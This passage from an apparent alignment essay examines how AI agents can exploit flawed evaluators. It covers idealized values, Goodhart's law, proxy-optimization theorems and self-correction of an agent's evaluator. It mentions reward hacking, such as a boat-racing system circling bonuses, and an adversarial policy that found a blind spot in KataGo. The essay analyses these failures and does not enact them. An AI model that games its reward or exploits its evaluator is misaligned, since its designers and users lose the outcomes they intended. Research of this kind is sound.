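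| A man is about to spend money on a grand piano that could save several lives | Vividly imagining what saving those lives means | Yes, if vivid imagination is part of grasping an option |
| A woman is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend | Learning where her passion comes from | Probably not, since this is a fact about her |
| A woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Seeing that she will lose money by trading in a circle | No, she may know all three cities well |
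| A woman wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this | Siding with one desire against the other | No |

Carlsmith thinks only the man with the robot puppy is making a straightforward mistake about how to get what he wants. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing appeals to people partly because they confuse the harder cases with that one.

Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. Judging from the table, one such difference is between giving people accurate information and settling conflicts among their desires. A reason for doing the first may not justify the second.

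### Two reasonable ideals that disagree

Carlsmith's main worry is about which idealization to use. Suppose someone who thinks of themselves as an altruist must choose between giving $10,000 to a malaria charity and buying a piano. Suppose also that a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic tends to turn its readers into egoists, and would do the same to this person.

One idealization has the person read everything, including the novel. The other gives them all the same facts about charities and pianos, but lets them avoid anything that they now regard as brainwashing. With some invented scores, the results might look like this:

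| Plan | Evaluator today | After reading everything | After avoiding "brainwashing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the charity | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Buy the piano | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The person gives the money away. Under the first idealization, they overrated the donation by 5 points and chose the worse plan. Under the second, they slightly underrated it and chose well. A supporter of the first procedure could say that people don't find out what matters by refusing to read a book. A supporter of the second could say that the novel replaces the altruist's values rather than revealing them. Both procedures seem reasonable, and Hebbar's formula gives opposite results for the same choice depending on which one we use for U_ideal.

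Carlsmith doubts that full information could settle the matter. The order in which someone learns things may affect what they end up valuing, even if they eventually learn everything. If people can't work out from ordinary knowledge of the world how to weigh their basic values against each other, it's hard to see why complete knowledge would let them.

A being with full information might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. This being says the result is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious, and that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

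Letting people's current attitudes pick the procedure has two problems, though the altruist would presumably choose the one that avoids the novel. First, people can be as torn about procedures as they are about anything else. Second, this approach makes it impossible for them to choose the wrong procedure, which doesn't match how people think. Someone who learns that their favourite method of reflection would make them give up a value they cherish may well decide that the method is flawed.

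Asking instead which procedure people would choose once idealized is circular. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote held under the best voting system. Requiring that a procedure produce people who approve of it doesn't help much, because a great many procedures would pass. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

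We can hope that all reasonable idealization procedures give the same result. If they don't, we can accept some vagueness, as we do about who counts as bald. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he put his resources into that. Similarly, we might say that a plan exploits an evaluator if every reasonable idealization gives it a much lower score than the evaluator did. By this test, a plan to eat bricks would count as exploitation, but the donation wouldn't.

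Some people go further and say that one may as well bet on agreement, since without it no answer is better than another and there is nothing to lose. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this suits people who are unsure of their values, but that someone with firm convictions has something to lose by deferring to a procedure that might lead them to give up something worth fighting for.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a slot reserved for its utility function. Anyone can find out what Clippy values by reading the slot, without having to idealize Clippy. People have no such slot, and Carlsmith concludes that they have to create their values partly by choosing.

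Hebbar's proposal works best for an agent whose values are unsettled but whose reflection would reliably lead to one set of values. If the look-alike agent is instead built like Clippy, with its scoring rule in the slot, then U_ideal is just that rule and the warehouse is not a mistake. If the agent's values are as jumbled as a person's, its current scores could be wrong, but there may also be no single U_ideal for them to be wrong about.

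### Reward as evidence about values

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed in 2024 that the rewards people feel, such as pleasure and satisfaction, are evidence about their values. The rewards are not the values themselves, just as the sight of a tree is not the tree. Their proposal offers a link between a person's present opinions and the values they are estimating, which Hebbar's framework seemed to lack. It also means that people could have been learning about their values long before they read about CEV.

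Drugs illustrate the difference between reward as value and reward as evidence of value. Heroin can produce intense pleasure, so an injection would be as valuable as it felt if reward constituted value. If reward is instead evidence of value, what we can infer from the pleasure depends on what caused it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that singing in a choir is something they value. If they do value it, they have an 80% chance of feeling wonderful after a rehearsal, and otherwise a 20% chance. They go along and feel wonderful. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they value it is now

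(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

Now suppose they start with the same 20% for taking a certain drug, which makes 99% of people feel wonderful whatever they value. The calculation becomes

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 0.2

The feeling may be much stronger than anything the choir produced, but they have learned nothing about their values from it. Someone might score the feeling with the choir's figures because they didn't know how the drug worked, and so wrongly conclude that they had found something they cared about.

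In shard theory, by contrast, reward helps to create values. A person who kept taking heroin would develop a strong heroin shard, and by Turner's definition of "value" they would then value heroin, even if their other shards opposed it. In Wentworth and Lorell's view, the same person's habits could change without changing what they value.

This appealing account of addiction requires a way to tell misleading rewards from informative ones. Carlsmith imagines bliss-producing machines whose users come to regard time in them as the highest good. He supposes that the reward signals are very strong but no different in kind from those from travel, good food or romantic love. Someone who treats reward as evidence can say that the machine works like the drug and that its users have misread their own pleasure. But people can recognize a faulty thermometer by comparing it with others, whereas the users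 would have to compare their pleasure with their memories of earlier pleasures and their considered judgments. After enough time in the machine, those may favour the machine as well.

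## Standards of error that need no hidden true values

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five essays, that humans don't have definite values. People who talk of estimating their own values assume that they do. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure of something people want tends to stop tracking it once they optimize the measure. Discussions of the law usually compare the measure with people's "True Values", which Steiner thinks don't exist.

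To work out a person's values, an observer has to decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the results to situations the person has never faced. Different decisions give different values. Steiner thinks no set of values found this way is uniquely correct, even if the observer knows the exact state of the person's brain.

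Steiner's final essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, therefore compares inferred values only with other inferred values. In easy cases this changes nothing. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to keep circling through the same three bonuses without finishing the race. Under any sensible model of the programmers, they wanted the boat to finish. In stranger situations the models give different answers, and Steiner denies that there is a hidden right one. He wants AI systems to avoid pushing the world into such situations, and to interpret people in the way that people want to be interpreted. He admits that this is circular but considers it acceptable.

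One commenter replied that Steiner had shown only that people's values are hard to infer, not that there are none. The commenter added that Goodhart's law describes the best case, because if optimizing a measure is dangerous even when true values exist, it can only be more dangerous when they don't. Steiner answered that he was criticizing the assumption that people have a utility function to check an AI against, and that the big question was how to talk about misalignment without one.

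The commenter's first point seems right, since a hard question can still have an answer. The second works as a warning to designers, but it doesn't support the claim that the look-alike agent failed by its own values. If the agent has no such values, it can't have failed by them. On Steiner's view, there need not be any further fact that settles whether it counts sparkling stones accurately or counts diamonds badly.

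### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Economists have had a similar argument about people whose choices depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups faced the same choice between going home with a mug and going home with money. The difference looks irrational, but we can't infer from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

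Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This approach is called "preference purification". Infante and colleagues object that it assumes a model of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent would form its preferences.

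They test the idea on Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, a vast memory and the self-control of Gandhi. He knows everything about what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but nothing guarantees that these facts determine a ranking. If they don't, SuperReasoner can follow his inclination towards the more prominent item, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning. If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had held it all along.

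Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. If energy companies sell the same product at different prices, customers who pay more than they need to have made a mistake, because the ranking by price doesn't depend on their state of mind, whereas no such ranking exists for cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues also allow economists to tidy up people's preferences to fit a model, just as a model of unemployment might give one address to a job seeker who has two homes. But the economist shouldn't claim to have discovered the person's real home. It may be equally wrong to claim to have discovered U_ideal, the function that Hebbar's agent tries to approximate.

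The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, replied that it doesn't require an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge as soon as it is over. We need only ordinary facts about her to say that she would do better by her own standards to choose the fruit. This seems right, though her case is easier than Joe's, because her regret and her concern for her health both favor the fruit.

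### Judging a plan afterwards

One participant in the debate over Turner's work proposed a simple standard based on regret as an alternative to U_ideal. An agent has been fooled by a plan if it judges the plan less favourably afterwards than it did beforehand. The participant's examples were an investor who discovers that the chance of losing a client's money was much higher than it had seemed, and someone who lets a friend talk them into trying coffee and finds it disgusting.

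If H(o\*) is the score that the agent gives the actual outcome in hindsight, it can take the place of the unspecified standard S in the earlier formula:

EU(p) − H(o\*) = [EU(p) − U(o\*)] + [U(o\*) − H(o\*)]

The investor's error belongs in the first bracket because the forecast was wrong. The coffee drinker correctly expected a cup of coffee but scored it too high, so that error belongs in the second bracket. An agent can therefore discover a scoring error in hindsight without appealing to U_ideal.

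Gilbert and Wilson (2006) would classify the coffee differently, because in *Miswanting* they define wanting something as predicting that one will like it. A person can order a cheeseburger, get one that looks and smells as cheeseburgers always do, and have no interest in eating it. The person correctly predicted what the burger would be like but was wrong about liking it. If all wants were predictions of this kind, every human evaluator would be an estimating one, and its target would be a feeling that the person can check. But the definition doesn't fit some wants, since a man who wants his grandchildren to be safe after his death isn't predicting that he will enjoy their safety.

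People make systematic mistakes when they predict their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe the *impact bias*, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. One cause is that people overestimate how much they will think about the event later. Someone who overestimates the pleasure of a new car might do better to spend the money on something else. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes another kind of mistake, in which people asked to judge how happy a blind person is tend to imagine *becoming* blind rather than *being* blind.

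Such errors can change a choice when they are larger for some options than for others. A buyer who overrates a car more than a holiday may choose the car and later judge that the holiday would have been better.

Because of the optimizer's curse, disappointment alone doesn't prove that the agent chose badly. To show that the agent failed, we need to find another plan that it considered and would have rated higher in hindsight. But people rarely get to try both plans, so the coffee drinker who found the coffee disgusting still has to guess whether the tea would have been better.

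### Which later judgment counts

There are also several later judgments to choose from. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from *experienced utility*, how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

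The patient would probably condemn his choice a second after the shock, but he has no complaint at breakfast the next day. A standard based on hindsight therefore has to specify when the person looks back. People with normal memories face a milder version of this problem, because their memory of an experience can differ from the experience itself.

Kahneman and colleagues report a study in which colonoscopy patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged the procedure as a whole. The average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted the later judgments fairly well (correlation 0.67). The length of the procedure varied widely around an average of 23 minutes but had almost no relation to those judgments (correlation 0.03).

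This pattern implies that more total pain can leave a patient with a better memory of a procedure. Suppose a patient rates three successive minutes at 4, 8 and 7. The total is 19, and the average of the worst and last ratings is 7.5. If the doctor adds a minute rated 3, the total rises to 22 but that average falls to 5.5. In a trial with 682 patients, researchers left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before, and those who had it remembered the procedure as less bad than the other patients did.

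Other experiments showed that people usually choose to repeat the episode they remember most favourably, even if this exposes them to more discomfort. So a choice can look right in hindsight even if it is wrong by the sum of what the person felt. Kahneman and colleagues say that their analysis, which judges memory against moment-by-moment feelings, applies only where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility the relevant criterion. They also note that everyone agrees duration matters once their attention is directed to it, which gives people a reason of their own to distrust the memory.

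Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explore basing economic appraisal on measurements of how people feel during their days, because people's forecasts of their feelings are unreliable. That would replace one fallible judgment with a record of many small ones. We could use such a record to assess an agent that cares about its feelings, but not one that cares about carbon.

### When the plan changes the judge

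Hindsight has a more serious weakness if carrying out a plan can change how the agent will judge it. Imagine a drug that makes its users regard taking it as the best decision of their lives. By the standard of hindsight, someone who rates the plan 9 beforehand and 10 afterwards has made no mistake, and someone who refuses the drug has missed an excellent opportunity. Many real addicts bitterly regret their addiction, but if a habit damages the judgment that would have condemned it, the absence of regret is poor evidence that the choice was good.

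Ignoring any later judgment that the plan itself has altered would exclude the drug, but it would exclude too much else. Kahneman and colleagues mention that people learn to like chili peppers and acquire a passion for opera. Someone who comes to love opera after sitting through a dozen performances also judges those evenings by tastes that the evenings produced. Most people would say that the opera-goer has learned something and that the drug user has been damaged. Both approve of their choices in hindsight, so that approval can't be what distinguishes the two cases.

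It may help to ask whether the person would have accepted the change beforehand, and under what description. Someone could want to become a person who appreciates opera but be horrified at the thought of living for a drug. This test is reasonable for changes that a person can foresee, but it uses the earlier judgment to decide when to trust the later one, even though hindsight was supposed to check the earlier judgment.

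The look-alike agent passes the test of hindsight without any drug, because it gives its stones the million points it expected. The version that treats sparkle as a sign of carbon fails, provided it finds out what it bought.

### One motive deceiving another

A standard can also come from disagreement within an agent at a single time. In Turner's example, altruism becomes a reason to buy a golden laptop once the buyer thinks the purchase would help the economy. Suppose that not buying scores 0. For buying, the desire for luxury adds 6 points, thrift subtracts 7, and altruism adds 3. The total is 2, so the person buys the laptop.

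If the person compares the purchase with what the same money could do for a charity, the laptop's altruism score falls to −1, the total falls to −2, and the person keeps the money. The argument about the economy may have been true, so the person need not have made a false forecast. It raised the altruism score by 4 points because it left out the comparison with charity, which is relevant to altruism. Buying the laptop is an exploiting plan by the definition used here, and the standard of error is the score that the person's own altruism would assign given a fuller description.

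It is less clear that the person has failed. They were misled about what would serve their altruistic aims, but they also wanted luxury and got a golden laptop. If the two motives have equal standing, we could describe the episode as a success by one and a failure by the other. To call it the *person's* mistake, we need some reason to think that their altruism represents what they want better than their desire for luxury does.

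Harry Frankfurt offered one such standard in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He observed that people have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug, he acts against the will he wants to have. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. Frankfurt's third addict, the "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, so he neither wants the will he has nor wants to be without it.

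If the buyer of the laptop wants to be moved by altruism rather than a taste for gold, the purchase fails by their own standard. The look-alike agent, as described, resembles the wanton because it acts on the highest score and has no view about which scores should move it.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still a desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. If its authority comes from a still higher desire, the same question applies to that one. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question remains open. This describes how people stop asking, but it doesn't obviously explain why they are right to stop there.

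Watson preferred to distinguish what people value from what merely moves them. A squash player who has just lost may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face without thinking that doing so would be at all worthwhile. He condemns the urge directly through that judgment, without needing a desire about his desires. The distinction fits this case well but, as Watson later conceded, it fits others less well, because a person can wholeheartedly embrace a course of action they don't judge best.

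Both accounts can explain why some internal conflicts are failures without supposing that the person has a hidden utility function. Both require the agent to have more than one source of evaluation, some with more authority than others. They also have the same weakness as hindsight. If the drug turns an unwilling addict into a willing one, both the conflict and the standard that condemned the habit disappear.

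People can also have conflicts between judgments, with no unruly desire on either side. Infante and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who found himself preferring a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, then by Savage's own theory the first preference implies

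0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000)

and the second implies the reverse. Savage could not keep the theory and both preferences.

Savage redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. Within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he chose, so he set them aside. That left the question of whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage happened to feel more confident about the new question than about the old ones. Given his theory, the inconsistency meant that he had to give up one of his two original preferences, but it didn't show which one was the error.

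Consistency is also too weak to be the only standard. The look-alike agent prefers more stones to fewer, whatever they are made of, and never contradicts itself.

### A proxy that leaves something out

The motives in the laptop case can all be sincere and still lead to a bad decision, because the argument draws attention to only some of what the person cares about. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth studies a formal version of this problem, in which an agent maximizes a *proxy* that accounts for only some of what matters. He asks how much we must assume about "true utility" to show that this goes badly.

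The model comes from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature, such as the amount of happiness or beauty. Each feature has a minimum. Resources are limited and every feature uses some, so at some point having more of one means less of another. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some. Neth calls the rest *unmentioned*.

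In Neth's example, x is happiness and y is beauty, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. The possible states are those where neither number is negative and

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3), which uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources. It can raise x for a while without reducing beauty, but after that it has to give up beauty for happiness.

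| Step | x, the proxy | y, unmentioned | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the spare resources on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut y to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut y to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step, but true utility rises almost to its maximum and then falls well below where it started. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. The agent still does this because keeping beauty does not raise the proxy.

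Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in general, every unmentioned feature is at its minimum when the proxy is as high as it can go. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, which would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged. The agent could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on a feature that the proxy does count, so the proxy couldn't have been at its highest.

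The argument depends on every feature requiring resources. If beauty required none, maximizing happiness would give the agent no reason to destroy it. In the diamond example, real diamonds, which contain carbon, cost far more than look-alikes, so an agent that counts only sparkling stones will drive the amount of carbon in its warehouse to zero.

The theorem alone doesn't imply that maximizing the proxy is bad. If the agent starts at (2, 2), true utility is 4, and maximizing the proxy raises it to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to show when maximizing a proxy does harm by adding a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the states that the constraint allows and that reach that level form a closed and bounded set, even if we ignore the features' minimums. Under this condition, maximizing a proxy can push true utility below any given level, as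 long as the minimum of some feature the proxy omits is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in the example, the agent would end with a true utility of about −5.7.

Neth objects that beauty in the example can't fall below 0, and that the theorem doesn't show any danger when the minimums are fixed at harmless levels. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do damage even when things can only get so bad.

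### A best state or an ordering

Neth replaces compactness with two weaker conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every possible state with the highest true utility has at least one feature that the proxy omits and that is above its minimum. In the example, the best state has a beauty of 3.32, so the condition holds. Maximizing the proxy drives beauty to 0, so it can't lead to the best state.

To apply this condition, we only need to know which states are best. Minimal Balance would still hold if we replaced the formula x + y with a score of 1 for the best state and 0 for every other state. Neth motivates the condition by imagining the features as parties who bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of them, and a fair bargain would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing.

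But an agent can miss the best state and still improve its situation, as it does from (2, 2). *Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the starting point. It holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. When the agent starts from (3, 3), the true utility is 6, and every possible state with no beauty has a true utility of at most 4.25. The condition therefore holds, and maximizing the proxy must eventually make things worse. The condition fails from (2, 2) because the starting utility is only 4, which is less than 4.25.

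Actual Balance requires an ordering of states from better to worse, but not amounts. Neth illustrates this with a function that squeezes x + y into the range between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

The state (3, 3) now scores 0.998, the state with no beauty scores 0.986, and (2, 2) scores 0.982. The scores have changed but their order hasn't, so the condition still holds from (3, 3) and fails from (2, 2). Giving 1 to the best state and 0 to everything else would not be enough, because we couldn't tell from it whether (3, 3) is better than a state with no beauty.

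Amounts do matter for measuring how much damage the proxy does. The agent that starts at (3, 3) ends up with x + y 1.75 lower than if it had done nothing, and 2.4 lower than the best it could have achieved. That 2.4 is the most it would be worth giving up to discover true utility and maximize it instead.

The ordering need not be complete. SuperReasoner might be unable to rank cake against fruit and still be sure that his present life is better than any life without friends. If his evaluator left out friendship, that one comparison would be enough to show that maximizing its scores would eventually leave him worse off, assuming friendship takes time or money he could spend elsewhere. Steiner's doubts are also less of an obstacle here, because models of a person that differ on almost everything in strange situations might still give the same result for a comparison like this.

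Actual Balance is a strong assumption, though. It says that no gain the agent could achieve elsewhere would make up for losing the unmentioned feature, and the gains it could achieve depend on its resources. If the limit in the example rises from 20 to 100, the agent can reach a happiness of 6.63 with no beauty at all, which is better than (3, 3) by the formula x + y. The condition then fails, even though the agent's values haven't changed. Minimal Balance still holds, since the best state now has about 5.64 of each.

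An agent that can compare states could also use the ordering to limit the damage. Neth suggests maximizing a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping. On the route in the table, this would leave the agent at 6.58, very close to the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which keeps changing the proxy to track the features that matter most and least at each moment, can reach the best state, but it requires the very measurements the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. To stop in time, the agent only has to tell whether things are getting better or worse. Neth warns that even this can be hard to tell, because harm may be delayed or have some other cause.

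The results also concern the long run, so they don't establish how soon an agent will begin to lose by following its proxy. The example shows that it may gain a good deal first.

Neth's conditions greatly reduce what a standard of error has to contain, but they still need an ordering that differs from the evaluator's. If the look-alike agent cares about carbon, carbon is an unmentioned feature, and the agent fails by its own ordering when it sells its last diamond to buy more glass. If its evaluator is terminal, the proxy and true utility are the same function. The best state by that function has no carbon, because carbon uses resources without adding to the score. Minimal Balance is then false, and so is Actual Balance, which implies it.

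## How an agent can correct its own evaluator

An agent can plan its own thinking as well as its purchases, including how many plans to compare, which kinds to leave out and whether to get a different evaluator. *Reflective correction* is an agent's use of its own judgment to find, avoid or repair faults in its evaluator. This sounds suspicious because the agent seems to be relying on the same judgment it is trying to repair.

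### Scoring the search

Hebbar, who proposed that the evaluator is an attempt to approximate the agent's idealized values, also described how such an agent could avoid a dangerous search. The agent treats "search everything and do whatever scores highest" as one more plan, and scores it by forecasting what it would lead to. The agent knows roughly how its evaluator works, so it expects that some plans would score very highly but turn out badly, and that the search would find one of them. It therefore gives the search a low score and does something else.

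The agent can reach this conclusion without looking at an exploiting plan. People who know they are easily talked into things can decide to skip a sales presentation without hearing the pitch. Similarly, the agent can consider a description of the search, which doesn't contain the plans the search would find and so can't fool the evaluator as they would.

A commenter on Turner's essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* located the fault in a simpler planner by writing out its steps. The planner predicts what would happen if it carried out each plan X, but never what would happen if it generated its plans by method Y. The commenter thought a future language model might learn to make the second kind of prediction just from reading an article about the optimizer's curse.

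The agent also has to ask the question early enough. If "search cautiously" scores 1 and an exploiting plan on the same list scores 100, the planner picks the exploiting plan. Turner's defender similarly argued that an agent that wants high grades will improve its grader only if some plan for doing so scores higher than every plan for tricking it. An agent can avoid this by choosing its search method before it starts searching, or by adjusting how it uses the scores based on what it knows about its evaluator.

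### How many plans to compare

Suppose nearly all of an agent's possible plans are sound. Their values follow the standard normal distribution, and the evaluator scores them correctly. One plan in 1,000, at random, is odd. It scores 100 but is really worth −100. The agent draws n plans and acts on the highest score, so it picks an odd plan whenever it has drawn one. If M(n) is the average value of the best of n sound plans, the expected value of the agent's choice is

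0.999ⁿ × M(n) − 100 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The last column of the table shows what happens if the odd plans really are worth the 100 points they score.

| Plans compared | Chance of picking an odd plan | Expected value if odd plans are worth −100 | Expected value if odd plans are worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.66 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.53 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −7.25 | 11.79 |
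| 1,000 | 63.2% | −62.04 | 64.42 |

If odd plans are worth −100, the agent does best by comparing six plans. A seventh would raise the average value of the best sound plan by about 0.085, but it would also add about a one in 1,000 chance of losing roughly 101 points, an average loss of 0.10. If picking nothing is worth 0, the agent would do better to pick nothing than to compare 19 or more plans. An agent that knows these figures can stop at six even if it has never identified an odd plan.

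If the evaluator is terminal, a plan that scores 100 is worth 100, and the last column applies. The agent should then keep searching as long as the search adds more value than it uses up. It can reason in exactly the same way about its own search, forecast the same choices just as accurately, and reach the opposite conclusion. To value the search less, an agent needs some reason to assign −100 to a plan that its evaluator scores at 100.

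### Replacing the evaluator

Stopping at six plans is safe but wasteful, since the best of 1,000 sound plans is worth 3.24 on average. The agent could get that much if its evaluator recognized the odd plans. Hebbar's agent will therefore switch to a new evaluator if it believes the new one is closer to U_ideal, its idealized values.

Suppose someone offers the agent a new evaluator that correctly scores odd plans at −100. The agent could then compare 1,000 plans and expect an outcome worth 3.24 instead of 0.66. But the winning scores would be much lower than with the old evaluator, which gives an average top score of about 64 in a search of 1,000 plans. Hebbar's agent accepts the offer because it compares the outcomes it expects, whereas an agent that wanted high scores from whatever evaluator it had would refuse.

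It should still be careful. If there is a chance r that the new evaluator is badly broken and will lead to a plan worth −100, the offer is worth taking only if

(1 − r) × 3.24 − 100r > 0.66

which requires r to be below about 2.5%. The agent also shouldn't look through a huge number of possible evaluators and install the one it rates most highly. That would be the same dangerous search again, with evaluators in place of plans, and the winner might look good only because of a fault in the evaluator that the agent was trying to replace.

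Turner considers this problem in an imaginary argument with a critic modelled on the alignment researcher Nate Soares. The critic says that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring the optimizer's curse back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to get "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, because then it would make fewer diamonds. The critic concludes that the AI still has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner more or less accepts this but thinks the AI has advantages that will help. His answer explains why the agent would want to be careful, but its success would depend on what it knows about its own faults.

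### Steering away from bad thoughts

Turner reaches a conclusion like Hebbar's without assuming the agent has a U_ideal. In his view, deciding what to think about next is a decision like any other, and the agent's values steer it. He imagines an agent that chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to. It could work on its methods of making diamonds, or it could search through plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might trick it into believing that the simulation makes lots of diamonds. The agent can predict that the simulation won't really lead to many diamonds, so it works on its methods.

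A more everyday case comes from Turner's story about value-child, a boy whose mother has made him care about working hard. On his first morning at school, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in maths class and learn less. Most of this happens unconsciously, and he just feels uncomfortable. He asks one of the friends about a homework problem and starts walking away. He has found and removed one thing that predictably makes him work less, without comparing every possible way to spend the morning.

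Value-child can still be fooled, as Turner conceded in the case of the amateur brain surgery. The boy could think about that plan for some time and still accept it, because he would be checking it against the same popular neuroscience that made it attractive. If he underestimates the damage an amateur surgeon can do to a brain, he will also underestimate his reasons for doubt. Turner also expects value-child to be fooled if somebody who wants him to work less controls what he sees.

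The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that this was reassuring enough. In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he pointed out that people already limit their thinking in the way Turner describes, yet they still get scammed and invent or join cults. Turner replied that in most of these cases other people had designed the ideas to win followers. Dai thought many crazy ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner said this had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had supposed, but that it wasn't a reason to design agents that search for the highest grade. Dai answered that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does.

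Dai's point about scale also applies to the example. One agent that compares ten plans has only a 1% chance of picking an odd one, but a thousand such agents will carry out about ten odd plans.

They also disagreed about whether an agent that holds back from maximizing would lose to one that doesn't. Dai expected it to lose. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that searches everything has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. With the figures in the table, an agent that compares 1,000 plans does far worse than one that stops at six. But both lose to an agent with a repaired evaluator, which can search as widely as it likes, so holding back is the best policy only for an agent that can't fix the fault.

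### What the agent has to know

The agent in the example couldn't have learned from the scores that its evaluator was wrong about the odd plans. Judged by score alone, those few plans are excellent, and scoring them again gives 100 again. To correct its evaluator, the agent needs to learn something about the faults from a source other than the faulty scores.

This knowledge can be general. The optimizer's curse is a theorem, and an agent can apply it without having found any of its own mistakes. The agent might also know how its evaluator came about, for instance that the evaluator's training never included fake diamonds. It can also learn from its own regrets and from other people's errors. Dai, for example, sees people falling for propaganda and concludes that some ideas could fool him too.

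An agent can also correct its evaluator by trying plans out, which works much better if it tests the right ones. Suppose it can discover a plan's real value in a harmless trial that takes little effort. If it tests plans at random, it needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of meeting an odd one. If it instead scores plans in batches of 100 and tests only the highest-scoring plan in each, it needs about 30, because the same selection that makes the evaluator's faults dangerous picks out the odd plans.

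Thinking longer with the same evaluator is a poor substitute for evidence from outside it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. The opponent played ordinary moves and lost even to amateur human players. But it found a blind spot in KataGo, and it won more than half of their games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. KataGo uses the network with the blind spot both to choose which lines to explore and to judge where they lead. The final result of a game comes from outside that network, so anyone who looks at the losses can tell that something is wrong.

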